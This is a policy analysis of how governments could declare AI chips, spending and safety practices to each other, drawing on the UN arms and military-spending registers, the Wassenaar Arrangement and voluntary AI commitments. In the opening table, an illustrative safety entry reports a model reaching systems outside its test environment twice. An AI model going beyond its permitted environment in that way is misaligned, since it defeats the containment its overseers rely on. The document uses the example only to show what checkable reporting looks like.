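|---|---|---|
| Testing | "We test for serious risks." | The project tested two models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, on stated dates before release. |
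| Outside review | "Experts review the results." | A named evaluator had four weeks of access to each model. |
| Response | "We address any problems." | The project delayed one model by six weeks after a cyberattack test. |
| Security | "We protect our models." | An outside team tried to steal the model weights in May and failed. |
| Incidents | "There were no major incidents." | A model reached systems outside its test environment twice. |

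Entries that can be checked reveal more to rivals. If a state reports that a model did alarmingly well on a cyberattack test, rivals learn something about the country's offensive abilities. The state could limit this by reporting that it ran the test and what it did afterwards, but not the score.

Companies already file voluntary reports of roughly this kind. In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process after that year's summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the accompanying reporting system. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* has standard questions, based on the code's 11 actions, on subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not certify them, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system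 for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed is not an endorsement.

Participation began reasonably well and then stalled. The OECD opened the system in February 2025, and *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed reports from 20 organisations. By May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD launched a revised version of the system in June 2026 and has since begun publishing analyses of the new reports, including *Governing agentic AI*, which covers how organisations oversee AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

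The OECD's main finding from the first round was favourable. Its announcement, which appears in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But organisations chose what to write about themselves, and those with little to report could stay away. Of the seven participants named in the announcement, five are American and two are Japanese. A US–China exchange could use the same questions, but Chinese developers may not have answered them before.

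The best evidence of how well such statements hold up comes from a study of earlier promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, took eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward and split them into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

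Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public documentation, so a company with excellent security could still score zero. They acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security. States would have the same reasons, so the security section of a declaration would probably contain the least information. A rival might also want to read that section most, because running a stolen model takes so few chips.

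The 30 questions are a useful model for a state's entry because anyone can answer them from documents. They also show how much work vague wording creates. The original commitments did not define compliance, and the White House created no way to monitor it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the evidence required and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

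The White House's newer agreement goes some way toward this. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use.
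2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has since agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, then have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The United States could therefore declare in February whether six companies had auditors, but perhaps not whether any auditor had found a problem.

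Even finished audits might not reach the government. Under the Accord, auditors report to the company's board, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Officials who wanted the findings for a declaration would have to ask for them, and a company might refuse or send only a summary. The Accord also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which own a lot of compute, and projects the government runs itself. For the Genesis Mission, the project on the American list that most clearly belongs to the state, the Department of Energy would have to write the safety entry and find its own auditor.

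## The UN Register of Conventional Arms and reporting of AI chip transfers

Governments already voluntarily report their trade in major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a public record that the General Assembly set up in December 1991. That was the year of the Gulf War, which Iraq had fought largely with imported weapons. By 31 May each year, governments report how many items they exported and imported in the previous calendar year in each of seven categories: tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers.

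According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, governments can also report trade in small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and portable missile launchers. They may also report the weapons their forces hold and those they bought from their own industry. For compute, the equivalents of these last two would be the chips a state has and the chips it makes.

A state that traded no major weapons can file a nil report, so readers can tell it apart from a state that didn't report. UNODA (2026) also accepts a "rolling" nil report, which stays valid for three years if the state doesn't plan to trade any in that time.

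Each transfer should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's returns. If one country reports sending 18 tanks and the other reports receiving 12, anyone can see the discrepancy in the online database. The Register has no inspections, so this comparison is its only built-in check, and it requires both countries to report. If 37% of states report, roughly the current rate, and reporting is unrelated to how much a country trades, both returns would exist for only 14% of transfers and neither would exist for 40%.

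Even when the exporter and the importer both file returns, the two often can't be compared. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, examined returns under the Arms Trade Treaty, which uses a form similar to the Register's. For 2024, 22 countries publicly reported exports of major weapons. Twelve gave actual deliveries, four gave the amounts they had authorised, three mixed the two and three didn't specify. Norway listed the destination of several exports as "multiple states". The Netherlands withheld the number of F-16s it had sent to Ukraine, and the Czech Republic left out imports from other EU countries. A mismatch between two such returns is therefore weak evidence that either country is hiding weapons.

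### Who reports

Although 175 states have reported at least once, far fewer report in any given year. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, counted 82 replies by mid-November in the Register's first year and 95 at the same point in 1998. Participation peaked in the early 2000s and then fell by more than half. UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops about reporting on conventional* (2025) reports a low of 46 states in 2017.

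| Year of reporting | States that reported | Approximate share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, to mid-November | 95 | 51% |
| Early 2000s, at the peak | More than 120 | Nearly two thirds |
| 2017 | 46 | 24% |
| 2024 | 69 | 36% |
| 2025 | 75 | 39% |
| 2026, to 23 August | 72 | 37% |

The last figure comes from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat. Some of these numbers are uncertain. For 2024, UNODA gives both 65 and 69 in the same yearbook, and it has since raised the total to 71. Late returns probably explain part of the difference. A compute register would need a dated list of who had reported so that readers could at least agree on participation.

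UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the world's arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. The returns for 2024 were hard to reconcile with that estimate. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2024* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2025) ranks the United States, France, Russia, China and Germany as the five largest exporters of 2020–24. Stohl and Bramlett list 68 states that had reported by 5 October 2025, four months after the deadline, and the United States, France and Russia are not among them. Of the five largest importers, only Ukraine had reported, while India, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had not. If France had sold arms to Qatar, for example, neither country would have reported the sale.

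The three missing exporters, the United States, France and Russia, supplied at least 57% of the world's major arms exports in 2020–24. This estimate is based on figures from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, which put the American share at 43% and the combined share of the top five exporters at 71%. France and Russia rank above the other two, China and Germany, so they must account for at least half of the remaining 28 percentage points. Importers' returns would fill in some of the gap, and eight more states, possibly including some of the large exporters, had filed for 2024 by August 2026. The 90% figure may be fair for years in which all the big exporters report, but it can't safely be assumed for any particular year.

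Few states use the optional parts of the Register. Of the 69 reports in 2024, 35 had data on exports of major weapons and 32 on imports, but only 15 described military holdings and five described purchases from national industry. More states declared their holdings in 1998, when the Register first published them. Deen (1998), in *United Nations*, reported that it covered the weapons in service in 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and France. Some of these countries gave only a total for each category.

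For compute declarations, 15 is more relevant than 69, because the invented state's 400,000 H100-equivalents are a holding, and states have been much less willing to report what they hold than what they trade. One reason may be that a foreign government usually already knows about a transfer, because it was the buyer or the seller.

### China's absence from 1998 to 2007

China reported to the Register every year at first, but withdrew in early November 1998 because the United States was including its arms sales to Taiwan in its returns. The United States had done so since 1996, and the 1998 Register listed 60 F-16 fighters, 30 tanks, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles and launchers delivered to Taiwan the year before. China's representative, Li Changhe, argued that the Register was for transfers between sovereign states and that Taiwan was a Chinese province.

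The United States listed Taiwan again in its next return, which covered 2,700 weapons for "28 countries and Taiwan", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reports 1998 Arms Transfers to UN*. The Arms Control Association counted 355 of those weapons as Taiwan's. China stayed out of the Register for almost nine years. On 3 September 2007, it announced that it would start reporting again because "the country concerned" had stopped listing Taiwan, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation in the UN* (2007). In the same statement, China committed to reporting its military spending to the UN.

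By China's account, the problem was Taiwan's status, and China had no objection to publishing its own figures. Its return to the Register in 2007 fits that account, but the dispute would also have been convenient for a government that wanted to avoid disclosing its arms exports.

The same dispute would be far more disruptive for AI chips. Taiwan is a buyer of weapons, but it is the main manufacturer of advanced chips, through the company TSMC. Almost every importer's return would have to either include the name that led China to withdraw or list no exporter for the world's largest flow of AI chips. Governments would have to agree on how to refer to Taiwan before anyone filed a return. They could borrow the wording of the World Trade Organization, which both China and Taiwan belong to and where Taiwan is a "separate customs territory".

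Other states stayed out of the Register because of what it omitted. According to the Arms Control Association, Arab states typically boycotted it for leaving out weapons of mass destruction, and African states largely abstained because it had no category for small arms, the weapons that mattered most in their conflicts. A chip register could face similar objections. A country that rents its compute abroad might see little point in a register that covers only hardware.

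### When reporting is a legal duty

The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted by the General Assembly in 2013, obliges its members to report their arms exports and imports every year. A legal duty does produce more reports. Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) found that 68% of the treaty's members had reported for 2024 by the cut-off date of its ATT Monitor, a yearly review of these reports. Late filing had raised this to 69% by August 2026, according to Nijs. For transfers in 2025, 61% of members had reported by then, and only 41% had filed on time.

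These rates are well above the Register's, but countries that join a treaty on the arms trade are probably more willing to report in the first place, and the United States, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia are all outside it. Compliance has also fallen as membership has grown. Of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015, 87% have filed one. By October 2025, 23 members had never filed a report.

The reports are often uninformative as well. Only 23% of members filed a report for 2024 that Control Arms considers detailed enough to be "meaningfully transparent", about a third of those that filed. Around 30% of reports are closed to the public. For ten countries, the public learned more from the voluntary Register than from the treaty reports. China files its treaty report privately but reports its exports of major weapons openly to the Register, and the other nine also published there what they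 had kept private under the treaty.

The treaty also helps sustain reporting to the Register, since members can tick a box that lets UNODA reuse their treaty report as a Register return. By October 2025, 68 states had filed with the Register for 2024. Of these, 62 were treaty members, or just over half of the UN members in the treaty. The other six were among the roughly 80 UN members outside it.

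A group of government experts reviews the Register every three years. The latest group, 19 experts led by Jimena Schiaffino of Argentina, began work in December 2024 and published its findings in July 2025. It found that a sizeable share of the returns for 2021–23 had come through the treaty's secretariat, and that these returns had raised reporting from regions where few states used to file. In December 2025, the General Assembly agreed to adjust the Register's scope in line with the group's recommendations.

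The box works because officials have already compiled the information for another purpose. A voluntary chip register would have no treaty reports to draw on, but many governments collect customs records and export license data. States would be more likely to file a return if an official could produce it from these records in an afternoon than if it required a new survey of companies.

### An invented gap of 19,000 chips

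Suppose two states simply copied the Register's form for AI chips. State A reports that it exported 60,000 H100s to State B in 2027. State B reports that it imported 41,000 from State A. After some awkward phone calls, their officials account for most of the difference:

| Explanation | Chips |
|---|---|
| They left State A in December and arrived in January | 8,000 |
| State B's customs recorded 500 servers, with eight chips each, as ordinary computers | 4,000 |
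| State A counted export licenses that buyers never used | 3,000 |
| Unexplained | 4,000 |

If the 8,000 chips did arrive late, they should appear in State B's next return. The form would not show whether the last 4,000 are missing because of another clerical error, because a reseller sent them on to a country that can't legally buy them, or because State B left them out when they went to a secret government project.

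Four thousand H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the efficiency assumed earlier, slightly more than the EU's threshold. A cluster of that size would also be much smaller than the 10,000-chip cluster that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. Matching can therefore reveal a quantity of chips that satellites might miss, though it can't show where they went.

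The confusion over licenses is likely to come up in practice. If the United States reported the H200s it had authorised for China and China reported only the few that buyers had received, the figures could differ greatly even if both were accurate.

A better form would ask for the details that caused the trouble. Here is how State A might fill one in:

| Field | Entry | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
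| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027, by date of arrival | Shipments over the new year |
| Basis | Delivered, with licensed amounts listed separately | Unused licenses |
| Chip and number | 49,000 H100s | Different units |
| Performance of each chip | 15,824 TPP | Unfamiliar chips |
| Form of shipment | 6,125 servers with eight chips each | Servers recorded as computers |
| Place of manufacture | Taiwan customs territory | Chips that pass through several countries |
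| Route | Through a free port in State C | Resale on the way |
| Buyer and its parent company's home country | A cloud company from State D | Foreign-owned data centers |
| Withheld | Nothing | Gaps that look like zeros |

State A's figure falls to 49,000 because the form excludes the 8,000 chips still in transit and the 3,000 that nobody bought. If State B also counts the chips inside servers, it reports 45,000, and the two figures differ only by the unexplained 4,000.

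The form also needs a lower limit, or states would have to report gaming computers. A limit of 4,800 TPP (total processing performance) per chip, a figure already used in American export controls, would cover the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. The limit might need reviewing every year. Tanks change slowly enough for a review every three years, but chip makers can release several new generations in that time.

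Nil reports would be useful from countries through which resellers might move chips. If an exporter reported sending 5,000 chips to a country that had filed a nil report, one of the two reports would have to be wrong. A nil report valid for three years would be much less useful, since a reseller can set up in a new country within months.

### What the Register's template would miss

A government is usually the buyer, seller or licensor in a weapons export, and tanks are hard to lose track of. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 500 servers needed to hold the unexplained 4,000 chips would weigh about as much as one modern battle tank. But a company can split those servers among dozens of ordinary freight shipments.

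Most chip buyers are also private companies that don't want competitors to know what they have ordered. Arms Trade Treaty members may withhold commercially sensitive or national security information, and 15 of the 50 states with public reports for 2024 did so. An exemption for commercial secrets could cover nearly every chip sale. States could avoid this by publishing totals for each country and giving the buyers' names only to the other government.

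Chips often cross several borders before anyone uses them. Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 chips in Taiwan, a manufacturer in Mexico builds them into servers, and a cloud company installs the servers in Texas. Adding up the export returns would give 20,000 chips, because each chip is exported twice. A reader can spot the duplication from the place of manufacture and the route, but only if the manufacturer knows where each server will end up, which it may not if it sells to a distributor.

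Some transfers don't involve a sale. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and could send thousands to its data center in Finland without anyone buying them. The form would have to cover every shipment across a border, whether or not the chips changed owner.

Remote use is a more serious gap. When the Chinese lab in the earlier example rents 20,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, no hardware moves. The import return shows only that the chips arrived in the UAE, perhaps years before the lab rented them. A register of transfers can't record the rental, so states would still need the separate line for chips they rent abroad.

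A register limited to transfers would omit chips that a country makes for its own use. It would include China's purchases from Nvidia but not Huawei AI chips that are both made and used in China, even though Beijing is building a domestic industry to replace those purchases. Production data could fill the gap, but only five states completed that part of the arms Register in 2024.

Where production data exist, transfers become a way to test declared holdings:

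holdings now = holdings a year ago + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Suppose a state declared 300,000 H100-equivalents last year and 400,000 this year. It neither makes nor exports chips, its suppliers report sending it 80,000, and it says it scrapped 10,000, so it should have 370,000. The other 30,000 may have come from a supplier that didn't report, or the state may have understated last year's total or inflated this year's. The test is weakest in the first few years, because nobody has checked the starting figure and any error in it carries forward.

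AI chip production is much more concentrated than weapons production, which makes the test more practical for chips. SIPRI identified 64 states that supplied major arms in 2020–24, and the 25 largest accounted for 98% of exports. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A few companies could therefore supply records for most of the world's new chips, even if many importing countries never filed a return.

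Because AI chip supply is so concentrated, a single refusal to report could ruin a chip register. The UN arms Register still had some value for 2024 without a report from the United States. But without figures from Taiwan or from the American companies that order chips there, a chip register would consist mostly of importers' reports, with nothing to compare them against.

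## UN military expenditure reports and state spending on AI

Spending is easier to count than chips in one respect, because every government already keeps accounts. In December 1980, the General Assembly set up what is now called the UN Report on Military Expenditures. Since 1981, states have used it to report their military spending each year. Like the arms Register, it is voluntary and public.

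The UN military expenditure report was originally meant to prepare for budget cuts. A review that the United Nations (2010) wrote with SIPRI traces it to a 1973 proposal that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and spend part of the savings on development aid. Checking a 10% cut required agreement on what a military budget includes, so experts drew up a standard table in 1976. Fourteen states tried it out.

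Governments never made the cuts. Experts reported in 1982 that comparing budgets would also require special exchange rates and price indexes for military goods, and perhaps a verification system. Western governments wanted comparable figures before they would negotiate reductions, and the Warsaw Pact opposed this. By 1994, the Assembly was treating the reports purely as a way to build trust. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* now describes publishing the figures as a first step, after which governments can meet to discuss them.

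The UN military expenditure table is still in use after its original purpose lapsed, which is why even a country with a few thousand soldiers gets a form with a row for nuclear warheads. Barnett intends his compute declarations as groundwork for verification, but if no verification agreement followed, governments could likewise be left with a form more demanding than reassurance requires.

### Four forms

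The columns of the standardized table are parts of the armed forces and the rows are types of cost. This is a condensed version of Bulgaria's return for 2024, in millions of leva:

| | Land | Naval | Air | Central support and command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 363 | 131 | 244 | 1,449 | 2,188 |
| Operations and maintenance | 38 | 39 | 113 | 393 | 583 |
| Procurement and construction | 548 | 207 | 201 | 217 | 1,172 |
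| Research and development | – | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 949 | 378 | 558 | 2,079 | 3,964 |

The full table has ten columns and 28 detailed rows, or 280 cells excluding totals. Bulgaria's table, for example, shows that its land forces spent 539 million leva on armoured vehicles. Few states report in this much detail, and Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues (2022) found in *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report* that no state had used the table in its full detail in 2020 or 2021.

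States can choose one of three shorter forms instead:

- **Simplified:** the four types of cost, divided among land, naval, air and other forces. Croatia reported €764 million for 2024, including €274 million on procurement and construction for its air force.
- **Single figure:** one total. Armenia reported about 549 billion drams.
- **Nil report:** for states without armed forces, such as Andorra.

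Kuwait and Liberia also filed nil reports in 2025, although both have armed forces. Kelly's *The reporting of military expenditure data to the United Nations* defines a nil report as a form returned with no data, so it may mean that the state spent nothing or that it is disclosing nothing. A nil report on AI spending would need wording that excludes the second meaning.

None of the forms has a row for AI. A military's AI spending could fall under purchased services, electronics and communications, electronics facilities, or research and development. Australia reported A$6.2 billion in purchased services for 2024, and readers could not identify a contract for AI computing within that total. Australia also reported all A$14.1 billion of its procurement under "other".

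Governments could already report military AI spending in the form's explanatory remarks, without any redesign of the table. UNODA (2026) encourages states to use the remarks this way for military spending on space, as an expert group advised in 2013. The UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters might take up the idea, since its theme for 2026 and 2027 is confidence-building and transparency (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026).

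### Who reports

An average of 23 states a year reported in the 1980s, 32 in the 1990s and 74 between 2001 and 2009. Participation peaked at 81 states in 2002 and later fell, ranging from 30 to 46 in the five years before 2023.

It has since recovered. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists 62 governments, of which 23 used the standardized form, 23 the simplified form, seven the single figure and eight the nil report. Qatar used a format of its own. The document compares the 62 with 57 in 2024 and 64 in 2023, but those earlier totals include late returns. Separating the late returns gives a fairer comparison:

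| Year | In the UN's July report | Including later returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 45 |
| 2023 | 59 | 64 |
| 2024 | 54 | 58 |
| 2025 | 62 | 66 |

Participation rose by eight states in 2025 on either count, to about a third of UN members. For 2026, UNODA told governments it would publish their returns in its online database, which appears to replace the yearly printed compilation.

Most of the biggest military spenders are missing from the July 2025 list, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The first three spent $1.48 trillion in 2025, just over half of the world total, according to AFP's *Global military spending surges on insecurity* (2026). Four governments filed after the list came out, so absence from it does not prove that a state did not report. But the gaps are long-standing. According to Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement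 and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, at the end of 2023 the latest American report covered 2015, the latest Russian one 2020 and the latest Chinese one 2021, while Saudi Arabia had never reported.

The United States briefly resumed reporting, filing a simplified report on 22 April 2024 that appears in the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2024). If states followed a similar pattern in reporting compute, a register would include France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Israel, all of which are on the 2025 list, but not the United States and China, whose rivalry is the main reason for having one. Britain and the United Arab Emirates are also absent from the list.

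Governments report military spending much more reliably to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) than to the UN. The OSCE requires its 57 members, in Europe, Central Asia and North America, to exchange their military budgets each year, and it keeps the figures confidential. For 2022, 46 members (81%) took part, while 32% of UN members reported publicly. Because the OSCE exchange is both required and confidential, the comparison can't show which feature matters more. The higher rate may also reflect the region, where governments report more readily to the UN as well.

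### Why states stay out

Most governments that don't report their military spending to the UN still publish the total at home. Of the 168 states whose military spending SIPRI estimated for 2021, 152 published a military budget in official sources, but only 43 states reported to the UN for 2020. DW's *More transparency in sub-Saharan military spending* describes a SIPRI study which found that 45 of 47 sub-Saharan countries published such figures at home. Only one African state reported to the UN for 2022.

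The 2010 review looked at what 90 states had put online. Each had reported to the UN at most once for the years 2002–08. The last column below shows which of today's forms they could have filled in from that material:

| Information online | States | Possible form |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly or very detailed breakdown | 16 | Simplified |
| Basic breakdown | 21 | Single figure |
| One total | 25 | Single figure |
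| No regular armed forces | 6 | Nil report |
| No information | 21 | None |
| No central government | 1 | None |

Sixty-eight of the 90 states could have filed some kind of report without releasing any new figures. SIPRI (2022) later used public budgets to fill in sample forms for states that had not reported. If outside researchers can complete a state's form this way, neither secrecy nor missing data explains why the state does not report.

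Secrecy is sometimes an obstacle. Viet Nam made its defence budget a national secret in 2012, which left SIPRI to rely on media reports. Other states publish a total but may not want to break it down. Weak accounting is another obstacle, particularly where armed forces spend money outside the budget.

For many of the rest, reporting is probably a low priority. Kelly reasons that countries that have reported once evidently have the capacity to report, but lack the commitment to do it every year. Only 30 states reported every year from 2001 to 2009, though 124 had reported at least once by 2010. Diplomats complain of "reporting fatigue", according to Inter Press Service. The 2010 review notes that many poorer states give the same information more willingly to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and suggests that the prospect of money may be one reason.

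The simplified form, which the UN introduced in 2002, seems to have replaced detailed reports more often than it attracted new countries. All 70 returns with figures in 2002, a record year, used the full table. The full table made up 69% of returns in the years that followed and 37% by 2025, when total participation was also lower. Some governments might have stopped reporting without the simplified form.

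Persistent reminders and training look more promising. Returns rose from 32 to 59 between July 2022 and July 2023, after UNODA made a special effort to encourage reporting. SIPRI also published its practical guide during that period. A compute register would need a similar office to chase late returns and help officials with the form.

It would also require more work from those officials. A finance ministry can usually copy a defence total from its budget, but few budgets have a line called "AI". Even military spending, which governments have counted for a century, is sometimes reported incompletely or incorrectly. States omit pensions from their UN reports more often than any other item, yet pensions make up 16% of the total in Australia's. Bangladesh's returns show naval spending falling from 38.1 billion taka to 1.1 billion in a year, which looks more like a mistake in filling in the form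 than a real cut.

### A table for state AI spending

A form for AI could keep the layout of the military table and change the rows. Here is how the invented state might fill one in, with made-up figures in millions of dollars:

| | Military and intelligence | National laboratories | Other agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 60 | 250 | 0 | 310 |
| Data centers | 20 | 100 | 0 | 120 |
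| Power | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Staff | 40 | 90 | 20 | 150 |
| Grants and research contracts | 50 | 30 | 120 | 200 |
| Purchased cloud services | 80 | 25 | 50 | 155 |
| Total | 253 | 507 | 190 | 950 |

The government owns 30,000 H100-equivalents and bought 10,000 of them this year at $31,000 each, which accounts for the $310 million in the first row. That row omits the other 20,000 because the government paid for them in earlier years. The smallest row, electricity, gives the best indication of the whole stock, but a reader would need to know the price of power to use it. At $80 per megawatt-hour, $15 million buys enough electricity for an average draw of about 21 megawatts, which would run 30,000 H100-equivalents at the 0.7 kilowatts each assumed earlier.

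The row for cloud services is just as easy to misread. At $2 an hour each, the state could rent about 8,800 H100s for a year with $155 million. That is nearly as many as it bought, for half the money, but it would have to pay again the next year to keep them. The form should therefore include chip numbers beside the dollar amounts.

The table would still omit most of the country's compute, because private owners hold 370,000 of its 400,000 H100-equivalents. It would also omit at least 70,000 of the 100,000 H100s that the national project uses, since those are privately owned. At $31,000 each, those 70,000 cost about $2.2 billion, more than twice the government's total declared spending.

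The government may have helped pay for them in ways that a spending table leaves out. Suppose it gave the private partner four kinds of support:

| Support | Value in the first year | What the spending table shows |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of land that would rent for $5 million a year | $5 million | Nothing |
| A $1 billion loan at 2% interest when banks charge 7% | $50 million | Nothing, or $1 billion if officials count loans as spending |
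| Exemption from a 10% sales tax on the chips | $217 million | Nothing |
| Electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour below the market price | $13 million | Nothing, if a state utility absorbs the loss |

Together these are worth $285 million, equal to 30% of the declared total. States could list them separately, with the type of support, its estimated value, the recipient company and the number of chips involved. The estimates would be rough, especially for land and loans. But the list would help readers apply the funding and privileged-compute tests of government backing to private projects, which they can't do with the main table.

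States can also spend money outside the budget. The 2010 review notes that some states buy arms with special funds, often from oil or other natural resources, and that some armed forces run businesses whose income never enters the state budget. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which owns HUMAIN, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates could buy chips in much the same way. The table would need another column for state-controlled funds and companies, because without it a Gulf state could truthfully declare a small total. That column might well be the largest in such a state's return.

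Officials could also count too much. SIPRI warns that NATO's new spending targets may blur the boundary between military spending and other spending on security. The boundary of "AI spending" is even vaguer, and a government that wanted to look ambitious could include ordinary office software that has a chatbot.

Finally, equal sums don't buy equal amounts of compute. The cost of engineers and electricity varies by country, and export controls can raise chip prices for only some buyers. The 1982 experts wanted to use price indexes to solve this problem for tanks and salaries. An index for AI would need frequent revision because newer chips do more work per dollar.

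## Confidential exchanges among exporters: the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments also exchange figures they never publish. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement tell each other in confidence about their sales of weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses, such as certain lasers and computers. They also report sales they have refused. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

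The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War body whose 17 members restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM closed in March 1994, and its members negotiated a successor with Russia in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The new arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 members and a small secretariat in Vienna. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, nine more countries have joined since, including India, Mexico and South Africa.

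The United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus are members. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not. The arrangement therefore does not include the main place where AI chips are made, or several of the countries that buy or host them.

### Two lists and four kinds of report

Members agree to control exports of everything on two public lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries, such as tanks, military satellites and ammunition. The Dual-Use List has nine categories, including electronics, computers and telecommunications. Its more sensitive goods also appear on a Sensitive List, and the most critical of those on a Very Sensitive List. How much a member must report about a sale depends on which lists the goods are on.

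The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) contains the rules for reporting. Members begin with general information about risks, such as front companies, smuggling routes and regions where an arms build-up could lead to war. The suggested headings for describing a "project of concern" in a non-member country are its level of technology, current status, future plans, missing parts and the companies involved.

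Every six months, members report their deliveries of arms to non-members. The reports use the seven categories of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, with some changes, and an eighth for small arms. Each report gives the quantity and the receiving country, and usually the model. Members have widened the categories over time. Since December 2002, for example, the warship category has covered ships of 150 tonnes or more, where the threshold was previously 750.

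For dual-use goods, members report both refusals and sales:

| Goods | What members report | When | Main details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Use List | Licenses refused, as totals | Twice a year | Item, quantity, destination country, reason |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each license refused | Within 30 days if possible, 60 at most | Item, quantity, names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen, stated use, reason |
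| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Licenses granted or goods delivered, as totals | Twice a year | Item, quantity, destination country |

Governments need information from companies to fill in the last row. The United States gets its figures by requiring exporters to report shipments of sensitive items to non-members, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived guide to the American rules.

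The last kind of report covers undercutting, when one member approves a sale that another has refused. Suppose the H100 were on the Sensitive List and a cloud company in a non-member country wanted 5,000 of them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Member A refuses the license |
| By 31 March, or 30 April at the latest | Member A tells the other 41 members who the buyer was and why it refused |
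| 1 June | Member B approves essentially the same sale |
| By 1 July, or 31 July at the latest | Member B tells the other members |

Member B has broken no rule, because a refusal by one member doesn't oblige the others to refuse. Member B also doesn't have to consult Member A before approving the sale. If the chips started running on 1 June, they could perform about 10^25 FLOP by 31 July, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold before Member A heard of the sale.

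The duty to report applies only if the two sales are "essentially identical" and less than three years apart. A buyer who came back under another name, or split the order among several resellers, might not trigger it.

### Reports about outsiders

The exchange differs from the UN systems in who reads the reports and whom they describe. This table compares it with the arms Register and with the yearly US–China exchange that Scher and colleagues outline:

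| | UN arms Register | Wassenaar Arrangement | Proposed US–China exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | The 42 members | The two governments |
| Subject | The reporting state's arms trade and, optionally, its holdings | Sales to non-members, and refusals | The reporting state's own AI systems and data centers |
| Timing | Once a year | Twice a year, with faster notice of some refusals | Once a year, with notice of large training runs |
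| Main purpose | General trust | Coordination among suppliers | Reassuring a rival |

Members can share more detail because the exchanges are confidential. A member can name a suspicious buyer and give its address, details it might hesitate to publish for legal or commercial reasons. However, the country under discussion doesn't see the report, so it can't correct mistakes in it.

Applied to a Chinese AI laboratory, the headings for a "project of concern" would produce much the same information as a declaration of a government-backed frontier project: what the laboratory is building, how far it has got and which companies help it. But China's rivals, rather than China, would write the entry, partly to work out which missing parts to withhold, so it would be unlikely to reassure Chinese officials who learned of it.

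### Performance before and after 2022

Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell how well members report. Anyone can count the returns to the UN Register, but no comparable public count exists for Wassenaar. The best evidence is indirect and comes from advice on meeting reporting requirements, which members adopted in 2015 and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) reprints. The advice recommends written procedures, reminders before deadlines and training for substitutes, so that reports don't stop when an official changes jobs. It also suggests recording whether a figure refers to licenses or deliveries, since confusing the two makes arms trade returns hard to match. Members would have had little need for this advice if everyone had been filing complete reports on time, but it also covers other reporting systems and gives no numbers.

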